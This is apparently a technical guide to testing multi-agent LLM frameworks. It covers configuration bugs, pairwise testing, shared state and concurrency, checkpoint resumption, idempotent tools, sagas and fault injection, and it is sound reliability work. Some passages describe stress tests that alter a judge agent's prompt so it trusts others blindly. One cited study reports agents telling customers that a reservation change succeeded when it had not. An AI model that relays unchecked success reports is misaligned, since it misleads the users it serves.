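| Operations | 101 (37%) | Calling a tool (24%), exporting a component (16%), running generated code (11%), repeated execution (8%) |
| Input | 56 (21%) | The kind of task (34%), unusual model responses (21%), the form of the message history (20%), code (14%) |

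Among the model settings, the client that connects to the provider was a trigger in 55 bugs and the choice of model in 39. Roughly 20 bugs, the 8% mentioned earlier, appeared only with a specific pairing of client and model, which is a reason to test combinations as well as single settings. Among the inputs, tasks that required several tool calls and tasks that involved images or other non-text data triggered five bugs each.

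The 92% does not mean that users chose wrong values or that frameworks ignored them, because every agent needs some configuration and the category is broad enough to include the choice of a built-in tool. The researchers also selected reports that contained code or a configuration, and they had no comparison group of working systems. Model settings may rank first partly because people use so many different models.

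Zhang and colleagues also looked for frequent combinations across the three groups, such as a certain setting with a certain input. None reached their 5% threshold, so they concluded that these conditions tend to occur independently. The evidence for this is weak because, if the threshold applied to all 273 bugs, a combination had to appear in at least 14 of them, and even the most common input trigger appeared in only 19. Rarer combinations could still matter, so a tester should not assume that settings and inputs never interact.

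### Covering combinations with pairwise testing

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four settings with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Pairwise testing selects a smaller set of runs in which each value of one setting appears at least once with each value of every other setting. Nine runs are enough for this example.

| Run | Message limit | Model client | Storage | Call timeout |
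|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | A | Memory | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 8 | B | File | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 8 | C | Database | None |
| 4 | 12 | A | File | None |
| 5 | 12 | B | Database | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 12 | C | Memory | 30 seconds |
| 7 | 20 | A | Database | 30 seconds |
| 8 | 20 | B | Memory | None |
| 9 | 20 | C | File | 5 seconds |

Four settings form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, for a total of 54. Each run covers six combinations, one per pair, so nine runs can cover all 54 only if none repeats, as in this table. Fewer than nine runs would not be enough, because each run covers only one of a pair's nine combinations.

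The nine runs cover a third of the possible triples. There are four ways to choose three settings, each with 27 combinations of values, which makes 108 triples. Each run covers four, so the nine runs cover 36. They would miss a fault that occurs only with client B, file storage and no timeout, because client B and file storage appear together only in run 2, which has a timeout of 30 seconds. Covering every triple takes at least 27 runs, which may be worthwhile for settings that control spending or permissions.

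The lowest message limit in the table is 8 because a normal run of the bridge team needs six messages. A limit of 5 would end three of the nine runs before the writer answered and could hide faults in later steps. A client that fails at start-up causes the same problem, since its three runs then test nothing else. Testers should fix the client and repeat those runs before counting their combinations as covered.

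Some combinations of settings may be impossible. For example, if the client and the model are separate settings, one provider's client may not work with another provider's models. The tester has to exclude such pairs and choose the runs again, and the new set may need more than nine runs.

Pairwise testing only selects the runs. Each run still needs checks that its settings took effect, because a framework that ignored the storage setting could finish all nine runs without an error.

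When a run fails, the tester should go back to changing one setting at a time. The CrewAI user whose log showed gpt-4o-mini first suspected the hierarchical process, in which a manager directs the other agents, because a sequential crew had worked. But only the hierarchical crew had planning switched on. Running it once without planning would have shown whether the hierarchical process or planning was the cause.

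## Testing shared state, handoffs and repeated use

A run with the right order and settings can still fail if an agent works from missing or outdated information. The agents in the bridge team share a conversation history, the search results and a count of the messages used. Other teams also share long-term memory, files or a budget. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for multi-agent systems, separates state that only one agent can change, such as its context window, from state that other agents can change too. By this definition an agent's mailbox is shared, because other agents write to it.

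A framework can fail to pass shared state to an agent, leak it from one run into another, or corrupt it when writes conflict. Zhang and colleagues attribute 10 of the 409 fixed bugs to context that the framework failed to pass on or keep separate, six to errors in the message history, nine to saving and loading, six to concurrency, and 17 to other mishandling of state or resources. These 48 bugs make up 12% of the total.

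| Recorded bug | What went wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph-5700 | A nested workflow could not read its parent's context | Check what the receiver got |
| SmolAgents-1097 | The framework stored a plan under the wrong message role | Check the role of each message as well as its text |
| AutoGen-6746 | Leftover state ended the second run at once | Run the same instance twice |
| AutoGen-6855 and LangChain-34925 | Saved records lacked some fields | Save, restore and compare |
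| AutoGen-4490 | The code did not wait for a write to finish | Delay the first write until the second has finished |

### Checking what the receiver got

LangGraph lets a developer place one workflow inside another as a subgraph. Each run has a context, a set of values that should stay fixed until the run ends. According to the forum thread *Support passing runtime context in Send API*, changing the context in one subgraph would change it for all the others. Values that need to change belong in the workflow's state.

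In LangGraph-5700 (printed in the bug study as LangChain-5700), the framework created a context for the subgraph without merging in the parent's context. A test for this bug puts a unique value in the parent's context and has a step inside the subgraph record what it reads. A second test should set the same field in both contexts and check which value takes precedence.

To check whether a value reached a subgraph, a test has to record the state from inside that subgraph. In *Subgraph state variables not accessible*, a LangGraph user reports that calling get_state() on the main workflow returned only the main workflow's own variables.

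When the receiver is a model, the tester can inspect the request that the scripted model saved. In SmolAgents-1097, described earlier, the plan's text did reach the model, so a test that searched only for that text would have passed despite the bug. The test should also check every message's role and confirm that an instruction to execute the plan follows the plan. A live run with only one model might not expose the bug either.

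In the bridge team, the verifier's request should contain the original question and one current result for each bridge. A tester can run a script in which a searcher corrects a rejected result, then check whether the request still presents the old result as current.

### Running the same instance twice

In AutoGen-6746, a termination condition ended the first run, but AutoGen did not reset its records of which agents had run and which were ready. The list of ready agents was still empty when the next task arrived, so the second run ended before any agent started.

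The basic test gives one instance two tasks in a row and compares the second run with a run of the same script on a new instance. Checking only that the second run finishes can miss leftover state. Suppose the bridge team's message counter does not reset. The first run uses six messages, and a second run without repairs brings the counter to its limit of 12 but still gets the right answer. No run fails until the third. Comparing the counter with a new instance's counter at the start of the second run would reveal the fault.

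The two tasks should concern different bridges, so that leftover text is easy to find. The tester should repeat the test for each way a run can end (an answer, the message limit, an error or a cancellation), because each may use different clean-up code. The tester should also check repeated tool use within a run. In AutoGen-6308, the framework closed its connection to a search service too early, and later searches failed.

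A multi-agent system should keep some state between runs and reset the rest. A chat assistant may need to remember the previous question, while a message counter should start again at zero. The designer has to decide which items to keep before a tester can judge the second run.

Sessions can also overlap. To check for leaks between them, the tester starts session A, pauses it after its searches, runs all of session B, which is about two other bridges, and then lets A finish. No request in either session should contain any reference to the other's bridges, and each session should have its own message count. Giving each session its own team does not guarantee this, because the teams may still share a cache, a memory store or a folder.

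### Saving and restoring at every step

A framework saves its state by converting objects in memory into text or bytes, which is called serialization. In AutoGen-6855, structured logs lacked data that appeared in the ordinary trace logs. Zhang and colleagues adapted this bug into LangChain-34925, the bug mentioned earlier that removed tool call details from the stored chat history. A restored history could then contain a search result without the request that led to it.

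For the bridge team, the test pauses the run after each of the six messages, saves the state, restores it in a new process and lets the run finish. The remaining messages and model requests should match those of an uninterrupted run. A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can continue. According to Microsoft Agent Framework's *State & Checkpoints*, that framework's checkpoints contain the state of each component, the shared state and any pending messages. The test should therefore save at least once while a result is waiting for delivery to the verifier.

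A quicker test saves the state, restores it, saves it again and compares the two files. It would miss a bug like LangChain-34925, where the first save drops the tool calls, so the two files match. To catch such a bug, the tester has to compare the restored objects with the originals in memory, using one message of each type with every optional field filled in.

Tests should also check how a framework handles invalid state. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) examined how five frameworks save and resume runs, mostly using ordinary code in place of live models. In one test, a step added an empty value to a list that should hold only text, and LangGraph saved the list without an error. If the run had more steps, an error appeared at the next one, after the invalid list had been saved. AutoGen, by contrast, rejected a saved state that Khan had tampered with.

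### Two agents and one budget

Suppose two agents share a budget of 100 and each spends 30, so the balance should end at 40. Each agent reads the balance, subtracts 30 and writes the result back. The two reads and two writes can happen in six possible orders, because each agent reads before it writes.

| Order of steps | Agent 1 writes | Agent 2 writes | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| read₁, write₁, read₂, write₂ | 70 | 40 | 40 |
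| read₂, write₂, read₁, write₁ | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| read₁, read₂, write₁, write₂ | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| read₁, read₂, write₂, write₁ | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| read₂, read₁, write₁, write₂ | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| read₂, read₁, write₂, write₁ | 70 | 70 | 70 |

In four of the six orders, both agents read 100 before either writes, and the later write erases the earlier one, an error database researchers call a lost update. The balance falls by only 30, although the team has spent 60.

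Simply repeating the run may not reveal the fault, because the six orders are not equally likely. Suppose each agent reads the budget at a random moment within the same second and writes to it one millisecond later. Their read-write intervals would overlap in about 0.2% of runs, so a tester who repeated the run 100 times would have about an 82% chance of missing the fault.

In a live system, the gap between reading and writing the balance can be much longer, because it includes any model call the agent makes to choose a purchase. A test with a scripted model that responds instantly shortens this gap and can miss a fault that users would encounter often.

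With controlled scheduling, the test sets the order of reads and writes. A stand-in for the budget store holds each one until the test releases it. The test can run all six orders, or produce a bad one directly by releasing both reads before either write. It then compares the final balance with a separate log of purchases.

The same method applies to AutoGen-4490, in which AutoGen started a write without waiting for it to finish. The stand-in delays the first write until the second has finished, and the test checks that the newer value remains. In the recorded case, the storage system raised an exception about inconsistent state. A store that accepted writes in any order could have kept the older value without raising an error.

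For a shared budget, the store can subtract the amount in one indivisible step, or it can accept a write only if the balance has not changed since the agent read it. In the second design, the later write fails, and that agent rereads the balance as 70 and writes 40. A lock also works, because it makes one agent wait until the other has finished. A test that holds back all writes until both agents have read the balance will hang on a correct lock, so it needs a time limit after which it lets the first agent write.

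Locks can also cause deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever. If agent 1 has locked the budget and needs a file that agent 2 has locked, while agent 2 needs the budget, neither can continue. The test lets each agent take its first lock before either requests its second, then checks that the system detects the deadlock and recovers. Two agents can deadlock even without locks if each is waiting for the other's message.

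### Research on concurrent agents

Finding six concurrency bugs in the study of 409 bugs is a poor guide to how often they occur in practice. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) explains that such failures are largely missing from failure taxonomies because current benchmarks do not make agents compete for shared state. The paper also treats the list of available tools as state that can change. A tester could remove the search tool while a search agent's model is responding, then check that the framework reports an error when the model calls that tool.

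*CoAgent* (2026) describes how existing systems avoid conflicts. Some run one agent at a time, which loses the speed of parallel work. Some divide the data among the agents beforehand, which is often impossible when agents plan as they go. Others give each agent a copy and merge the copies at the end, which does not prevent every conflict. Locks and version checks suit short database operations, but agents may run for hours or days. A lock held that long would block the other agents, and a failed version check could waste hours of work. *CoAgent* proposes using the model's understanding of the task to deal with conflicts, which adds another model decision for the team to test.

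The paper also describes two agents that left a computer cluster in a state they could not have produced by running one after the other, in either order. This suggests a general oracle that checks whether the final state matches the result of running the agents one at a time, in some order. In the budget example, both orders give 40, so 70 is wrong.

*S-Bus* (2026) studies agents that read the same version of shared data and then overwrite each other's changes. It reports no corruption of the type it tested for in 884,110 writes. It also reports an exhaustive check of 20.8 million states in a small model of its protocol. These results cover only lost changes. As *S-Bus* acknowledges, they don't show whether the combined text makes sense, so a team still has to check the content.

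### Stopping a run and resuming it

A program may stop mid-run because of a crash, a restart or a pause for human approval. A reply to CxyZyr in *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution* explains that LangGraph saves state only between steps, so a step cancelled midway will run again. Khan found that even completed work can run again.

| Framework | What the documentation promises | What happened on resume |
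|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Successful steps do not run again | A completed task ran again after a crash, but not after a pause for approval |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, checkpoint feature | Completed work does not run again | A completed step ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting for an event | Developers must make earlier work safe to repeat | Earlier work ran again, as documented |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Runs can stop and resume | After a crash inside a step, the run could not resume |

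Checking only CrewAI's final state would have missed the repeated step. CrewAI rebuilt the state from its initial values, so a counter ended at 11, as it would have if each step had run once. Only a log outside the framework showed that the first step had run twice. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the saved state looked correct.

The test should therefore count actions in a separate log and kill the process at many points. Khan's two-task LangGraph run saved data five times. Killing it after any of the first four saves made completed work run again, although every run recovered. The test must also check that the run finishes, because a run that fails to resume, as pydantic-graph's did, repeats nothing. Pauses inside nested workflows need their own test. In *[LangSmith Studio Issue] when resuming from an interrupt inside a subgraph*, a user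 reports that a run restarted when resumed from a pause inside a subgraph, although resuming at the top level worked.

Approval steps can also run an approved action more than once. When Khan sent the same approval to LangGraph from two processes at once, the action ran twice in all ten repetitions with each of two databases. With 16 processes, it ran 16 times. Sending the approval again after the run had finished caused no problem, so a test has to send the second approval while the first is still in progress. The action can be duplicated for as long as the approved step is running, which could be many seconds if that step waits for a model. Runs with separate identifiers did not interfere with each other.

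When a person returned to a saved approval and gave a different answer, LangGraph also reused the first answer. This happened in all 80 runs with live Claude models. A test should approve an action, return to the same checkpoint, refuse the action, and check the outside log for a second action.

These results come from a preprint by a single researcher who had not yet published the test code. Several reproduce bugs that other developers had reported, which makes them more credible, but a team should repeat the tests on its own version.

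### Making repeated actions safe

A framework cannot prevent every repetition. If a payment goes through and the program crashes before recording it, the saved state looks the same as if the payment had never happened. The safest remedy is to make the tool idempotent, so that repeating a request has no further effect.

Developers often prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller attaches to the request. The payment tool stores the key with the result. If a request with the same key arrives again, the tool returns the stored result without paying again.

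The framework has to create and save the key before the first attempt, because a retry with a new key would look like a new payment. Deriving the key from the model's text is risky, since the model may word the request differently when the step runs again. Combining the run ID with the step number is more reliable, provided both stay the same after a resume.

Three tests cover the main cases. The first drops the tool's reply after the payment has gone through, lets the agent retry, and checks that only one payment was made. The second sends two requests with the same key at the same moment, because a tool that looks up the key and stores it in separate steps has the same fault as the shared budget. The third makes two intended payments of the same amount and checks that both go through, because a tool that rejected every similar payment would pass the first two tests.

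### Undoing completed steps

Idempotency does not help when a later step fails and earlier ones no longer make sense, as when a system books a hotel for a trip and then cannot book the flight. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method called a saga for databases in 1987. Each step in a saga has a compensating action that reverses its effect. If step j fails, the system runs the compensating actions for steps j − 1 down to 1.

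*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to teams of agents. In one example, the system books a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and then the flight. It keeps three records outside the models' context: the bookings, a log of operations with the action that would undo each one, and the dependencies between steps. Separate agents check the plans.

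Chang and Geng compared the design with four models on four scheduling problems. In one, a driver reached the airport at 12:40 pm, and a traffic alert arrived at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leave for the airport at 1:05. A log of completed actions could prevent this mistake if the planner receives it. A test can check whether the request sent to the planner includes the log.

The evidence that *SagaLLM* works better is limited. The paper gives example schedules but no success rates or numbers of runs. It claims that only *SagaLLM* handled the traffic alert correctly, yet it also describes the schedule from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. The experiments covered only scheduling, so they did not test whether the system can cancel real bookings.

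A team that uses compensating actions should make each step fail in turn and check that the right cancellations follow in the right order. One test should let a booking succeed but lose the confirmation. The saga formula skips the failed step on the assumption that it had no effect, so this booking would remain active unless the system checks with the provider. The team should also check the budget after the cancellations, because fees may reduce the refund.

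A cancellation can itself fail, or the program can crash halfway through the sequence. Compensating actions therefore need to be idempotent too, and if one keeps failing, the system should tell a person which bookings remain active.

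## Injecting faults into agents and messages

Several tests in the earlier sections deliberately cause faults, for instance by killing a process or dropping a tool's reply. Fault injection does this systematically. The tester introduces a fault into a run and observes whether the system detects it, contains it or recovers. Engineers have long used this method on hardware and distributed software, because many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. In chaos engineering, they inject faults even into live production systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the principles of chaos engineering to agents that use tools.

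Language models make the results harder to interpret. If part of a searcher's report in the bridge team goes missing, a conventional program would probably reject the message because a required field is empty, but the verifier's model can approve whatever is left if it looks plausible.

### Choosing a fault and confirming that it arrived

The tester first decides what to break and where. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) injects faults at three points in a team's work: requests for work, observations returned by tools, and evidence that one agent passes to another for checking or a decision. The table also includes faults in an agent's instructions and in message routing.

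| Place in the bridge team | Example of a fault | Response the test should look for |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's instructions | The verifier's prompt tells it to accept every result | Another check still catches a wrong date |
| Request for work | The planner's assignment to searcher 2 never arrives | The framework notices the open assignment and sends it again |
| Observation | The search tool returns an outdated page | The searcher or the verifier consults another source |
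| Evidence handoff | A searcher's report arrives without the date | The verifier rejects it and asks again |
| Message routing | The same report arrives twice | The framework discards the copy |

Testers should inject faults at the level they want to test. Zhou and colleagues also disrupted the network beneath the agents, and 36% of those 3,600 runs showed none of the symptoms they tracked. Network protocols detect and repair many errors on their own. Duplicated network packets, for example, did not reach the agents as duplicated messages, whereas automatic retries consistently did. To test how agents handle a repeated message, testers should repeat the message rather than the packets that carry it.

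The next step is to confirm that the fault took effect. A run may end before it reaches the injection point, and counting it as a run that survived the fault would make the system look more robust than it is. Zhou and colleagues compared each original message with the delivered one and excluded 318 of 16,200 planned injections because they had never taken effect. Seyedghorban and colleagues explain that llmmas-otel, described earlier, marks each injected fault on the trace span of the affected message or model call, which helps with this check.

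A tester who uses a model to produce a fault also needs to check the fault's content. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compares two ways to create a faulty agent. The first is to rewrite the agent's profile so that it should make subtle mistakes, and the second is to insert errors directly into its messages. Agents with a rewritten profile sometimes made no mistakes, so a test that relied on the profile alone would have counted some healthy runs as faulty.

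### Measuring the loss against clean runs

Each faulted run needs a clean run of the same task with the same model, workflow and settings. Zhou and colleagues passed the messages of their clean runs through the same interception code, which left them unchanged. If such code slows messages down or alters their format, it affects both runs, so the tester will not attribute its effects to the fault.

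Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, measure the effect of a fault *f* with a robustness score:

RS_f = (tasks that succeed with fault *f*) / (tasks that succeed without any fault)

Zhou and colleagues use the clean-conditional loss:

L_clean = (faulted runs that fail although their matched clean run succeeded) / (faulted runs whose matched clean run succeeded)

If both measures use the same runs, a robustness score of 70% corresponds to a loss of 30%. Both leave out tasks that the system can't solve even without a fault. This matters for a system like Camel, one of the three that Jia and colleagues tested, which solved only 33% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 when no fault was injected. Without those fault-free runs for comparison, a harmless fault would appear to cause failures in 67% of runs.

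With only one clean run per task, a harmless fault can still appear to cause losses, because agents vary between runs. Suppose the bridge team has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It answers about 80 correctly in the clean run. If the tester repeats those 80 with a fault that has no effect, the team will answer about 64 correctly, for a robustness score of 80% and a loss of 20%. If the team instead always answers the same 80 questions correctly and never the other 20, the measured loss is zero.

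The tester can tell these cases apart by doing a second clean run and calculating its loss as if it were the faulted run. A faulted run's loss is evidence of an effect only if it is clearly higher than this. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of corrupted model weights, uses more runs, with 8 to 13 clean and 15 to 25 faulted for each of its 218 tasks.

Scripted models remove most of this variation, so they suit tests of faults that the framework should handle, such as a lost or duplicated message. Testing faults in message content, such as a wrong date, requires a live model that can detect them.

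### Recording detection and recovery

The final result hides much of what happened between the fault and the answer. Jia and colleagues therefore add three rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Example in the bridge team |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Runs with a protective response ÷ all runs with the fault | The verifier rejects a report without a date |
| Local success | Runs in which the response corrected the fault ÷ runs with a response | The searcher supplies the missing date |
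| Final success | Runs that reached their goal ÷ runs with a response | The writer names the correct bridge |

The rate at which faults are corrected and the rate at which tasks succeed can differ widely. When Jia and colleagues corrupted tool calls, retries and similar mechanisms corrected the fault in every run in which they responded, but in some groups of runs the final success rate was only a little above 61%. A tester who counted only successful retries would have missed the tasks that failed anyway.

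The occurrence rate depends on what counts as a response. For faults in an agent's own instructions, Jia and colleagues report a rate of 100%, reasoning that a changed prompt always triggers a prompt-level response. Yet when an agent was told to trust others blindly, two of their systems had a final success rate of 0%. A team that uses these rates should count only visible signs of detection, such as a rejection, a warning or a repeated request.

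### Faults in plans, roles and instructions

Jia and colleagues injected 15 types of fault into three systems by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or rerouting messages. They tested each system with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3, running each task once per condition. MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed sequence of roles, Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send answers back for correction, and Camel pairs two agents that work through a simulated shopping site.

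| Fault | MetaGPT's robustness score | Table-Critic's robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that nobody can carry out | 43.84% with DeepSeek-V3, 55.90% with GPT-5 | Above 89% with both models |
| Conflicting roles in one agent's prompt | 24% to 32% | 91.05% with DeepSeek-V3, 79.31% with GPT-5 |
| Orders to trust another agent blindly | 0% | 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3, 6.32% with GPT-5 |
| Contradictory or vague requests from the user | At most 13.7% | 17% to 41% |

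With DeepSeek-V3 and no injected fault, MetaGPT solved 146 of its 164 tasks (89%). It still solved 64 of those 146 after the researchers inserted circular steps, missing tools or similar defects into the plan, which gives the score of 43.84%. MetaGPT passed the defective plan on, while Table-Critic's judge could send its plan back.

Jia and colleagues attribute the gap of about 45 percentage points to this feedback loop. This is plausible, but the two systems also had different tasks and prompts. A stricter test would rerun the same table questions on Table-Critic without the loop.

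The low scores for faulty user requests are also hard to interpret. In one example, "Sort by revenue descending" became "Organize the data appropriately". No agent can reliably recover the original request from this, so the best response would be to ask the user. A low score may therefore mean that the system lacks a way to ask, or that it did ask and was marked wrong because the test accepts only a finished answer.

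### Why the stronger model did worse under blind trust

To create the blind-trust fault, the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept everything the answering agent produced, and then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. The multi-agent system could recover only if the judge disobeyed its instructions.

GPT-5 mostly obeyed, and only 22 of the 348 tasks it had solved without a fault still succeeded. DeepSeek-V3 often challenged the suspicious reasoning anyway, and 221 of its 313 tasks still succeeded. These counts are calculated from the paper's percentages. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with one trial per task. Jia and colleagues report that the judge accepted the errors in about 93.68% of failed GPT-5 runs, but exactly the same share of tasks failed, so this figure may simply be the failure rate.

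This result does not show that DeepSeek-V3 is safer in general. A judge that ignores harmful instructions may also ignore useful ones. When MetaGPT received invented facts, its robustness score was 45.34% with GPT-5 and 23.29% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5, the stronger model, scored higher because it more often checked what it was told against the original task.

For the bridge team, the equivalent test is to instruct the verifier to approve every result and make one searcher report a wrong date. If the wrong bridge then reaches the user, the verifier's prompt was the team's only protection against the error. A second check with its own instructions, or code that requires a source for each date, would still work when the verifier's prompt is faulty.

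### Faults in messages

Zhou and colleagues studied messages in more than 29,000 runs, using 100 tasks from five areas, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They built three workflows in AutoGen and ran them with three models.

| Workflow | Path of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Sequential | Worker to verifier to the agent that decides |
| Flat | The same path, plus a direct copy from worker to the deciding agent |
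| Hierarchical | Worker to a supervisor that both checks and decides |

The faults in the main experiment dropped requests for work, or dropped, delayed, shortened, corrupted or replaced evidence on its way to the next agent. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in failure. The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%.

Almost all of the flat workflow's advantage came from the second path. When evidence was lost on the way to the verifier, the deciding agent still had the direct copy, and the success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than in the other workflows. When the fault occurred earlier, before the worker had produced any evidence to copy, the difference was below one point. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence handoff, where the second path helps, so the 53% depends heavily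 on the choice of faults. With more lost assignments in the test set, the three workflows' success rates would have been much closer.

A team can also recover if it gets another chance to collect the information, as the website administration tasks show most clearly. The table gives success rates with DeepSeek V4 Flash when a message disappeared, for tasks that had succeeded in the clean run.

| Workflow | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost evidence |
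|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The worker in these tasks calls its tools repeatedly, so it can fetch a lost observation again. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost observation, 82 later received a new copy of the data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a new copy failed. The worker made no more tool calls after handing over its evidence, so only the second path could replace a lost handoff. In three of the other areas, the agents never fetched lost information again, and every run with a lost request or observation failed.

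On a shared set of 1,408 cases with injected faults, changing the model fixed only 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat workflow fixed 19.3% to 27.0%.

### Silent failures and a strict definition of success

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continued without an immediate rejection or stop and failed later. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The rate depended on whether the damaged message still looked normal.

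| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content corrupted | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

The complete records cover about two-thirds of all failures, so the overall share could differ somewhat. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern when it injected 12 types of fault into the responses that tools return to an agent. Across five agent configurations, agents passed an average of about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only about 48% of those in which the tool returned bad data.

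The second path in the flat workflow barely reduced silent failures, from 17.6 per 100 runs in the sequential workflow to 16.6. Other failures became much rarer, so silent failures made up 52% of those that remained. An undamaged copy probably helps only if the deciding agent notices that the other copy is damaged. *OrchestraBench* (2026), which measures how well different routing policies contain injected faults, cites a related result from a test of hard science questions. At least one agent had the correct answer in 95.5% of cases, but the team returned it in only 87.4%.

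The failure rates also reflect a strict definition of success. For tasks that rely on evidence, Zhou and colleagues may require the expected evidence as well as the right answer. One run on a discussion site counted as a failure even though its final answer was correct, because the verifier had accepted a message with three required fields missing. The rule makes sense if a user needs a checked answer. It also means the 80.2% is not the share of users who would have received a wrong answer.

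The definition may help explain why the damage from the same fault varied so much between areas. With the flat workflow, corrupted content caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs and 3.1% of software repair runs. Missing content caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software repair runs. A team therefore can't rely on a ranking of faults from another application and has to inject faults into its own tasks.

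### Why two studies disagree about message faults

Jia and colleagues describe communication faults as the mildest kind, with robustness scores above 93%, but Zhou and colleagues find that message faults usually cause the run to fail. The two groups use the same name for different things.

Jia and colleagues repeated messages, sent them back to their sender or delivered them to agents that had no use for them, but the content stayed intact and the intended receiver could still get it. The researchers injected these faults only into MetaGPT, because the other two systems have no separate communication module. MetaGPT's code discards duplicates and lets each agent read only messages from relevant roles, so the faults never reached the models, and the score shows that this filter worked.

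Zhou and colleagues mostly removed or altered information that the next agent needed, and a filter cannot restore missing information such as a date. One of their experiments also suggests that the filter explains the mild results. Duplicated and lost messages left the unprotected workflow with no successful runs, but resending lost messages and discarding duplicates raised success to 100%.

Jia and colleagues found more severe effects when they removed content, although they classify that fault under planning and memory. Camel's robustness score fell to about 67% when important information was removed. MetaGPT's stayed above 90% because its agents could look the information up in a shared pool of messages. This pool works much like the second path in the flat workflow.

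The word "hierarchical" is also confusing because it covers different designs. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports that hierarchical teams lost the least accuracy when one agent was faulty, at 5.5 points, compared with 10.5 for flat teams and 23.7 for linear ones. Its hierarchical teams had a leading agent that compared several answers to the same question. The supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical workflow had nothing to compare because it received evidence from a single worker. To predict how a design will perform under a fault, a tester should trace where each piece of information could still come from, rather than rely on the design's name.

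### Which protection works against which fault

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 further runs. Execution protection resends lost messages and discards duplicates. Evidence protection checks that a message contains the expected information and, if it doesn't, fetches the information again.

Of 106 runs that failed without protection, execution protection rescued 72 and evidence protection rescued the other 34, with no overlap. Evidence protection raised the success rate from 55.6% to 100% when content was missing and from 50% to 100% when the evidence belonged to the wrong item. In a separate test on the discussion site, it raised the success rate to 77.8%, the same as without any fault.

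An agent that fetches information again has to go back to the source. If the verifier in the bridge team instead asks for another copy of the corrupted report, it receives the same wrong date. The researchers also applied the same fault to the recovery attempt, with 18 runs in each condition.

| Where the fault occurs | Sequential: successes without and with protection | Flat: successes without and with protection |
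|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| First handoff and every recovery message | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The sequential workflow would have scored perfectly on a recovery test that injects the fault only once. Testers should therefore repeat each fault on the recovery path, then inject it on all paths at once to see how the system behaves when recovery is impossible.

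A run can also succeed despite errors along the way. In a related test of the flat workflow without protection, every faulted run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent accepted incorrect evidence at some point. Evidence protection removed these errors and left the success rate unchanged. The errors would have mattered if the second path had also failed.

Checking first and fetching again only when necessary took two fewer web requests per clean run than fetching every time, a reduction of about 13% to 15% of the total. The check was feasible because the researchers knew exactly which fields and items to expect, and it would be much harder to write for open-ended work such as a research summary. All the results come from one framework and three simple workflows, and the main protection results come from a narrow set of tasks, so the perfect scores give little reason to expect the same from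 other systems.

### When an injection result is valid evidence

Suppose the search tool in the bridge team returns a wrong date and the verifier approves it. A tester can conclude that the verifier ignored evidence only if the verifier had seen the correct date before it approved the wrong one.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies 1,191 faulted runs of single agents that handle retail and airline requests. The researchers tested five models with four types of fault, and injected faults only into tasks that the same model had solved without one. In one type, an agent asks a tool to change a reservation and the tool reports success, although nothing has changed. The agent can detect the fault by reading the reservation again.

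In the 141 runs in the main analysis of this fault, 101 agents relied on the false report, for instance by telling the customer that the change had gone through.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it first relied on the report | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The false report spread in all 101 runs, but only 17 had an agent that saw contrary evidence and still relied on it. An agent that never checks needs a rule or code that makes it reread the reservation, while an agent that sees the contradiction and carries on needs a different model, clearer instructions or an independent check.

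Two models with the same score can need different fixes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false report in every run, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation, while GPT-5.6 Terra usually saw it too late. Removing a small interface cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation increased the number of runs in which they relied on the report from 76 to all 115.

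He and colleagues include a fault in the test set only with proof that an agent could have discovered it in time using its normal tools and permissions. Evidence against the fault must come from a source that is at least as authoritative as the faulty one and that the injection did not alter. The evidence must also concern the same item and request, and be sufficient to contradict the fault given what the agent already knows. For the bridge team, the tester should show that the verifier can reach a reliable page with the correct date before it has to approve. If the verifier has no search tool, its approval of a wrong date is a weakness of the design and provides little evidence about the model.

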